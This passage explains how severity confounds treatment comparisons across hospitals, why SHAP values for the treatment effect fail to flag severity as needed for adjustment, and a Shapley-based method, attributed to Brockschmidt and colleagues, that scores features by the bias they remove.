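If the data do record severity, comparing patients of equal severity removes the bias, as long as each hospital has both treated and untreated patients at each level. But SHAP values for the treatment effect would not show that the adjustment needs severity. Severity lowers the outcome by 2 with or without treatment, so it cancels out of the treatment effect and its SHAP value is zero. An analyst who dropped severity for that reason would bring the bias back.

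Brockschmidt and colleagues therefore apply the Shapley formula to the bias itself, scoring each feature by how much bias it removes when the analysis adjusts for it. In the version where the treatment does nothing and the hospitals are equally large, the average bias is −0.5, and their method would attribute all of it to severity and none to the hospital. The method can score only recorded features, so an unrecorded confounder could still create or hide a subgroup.
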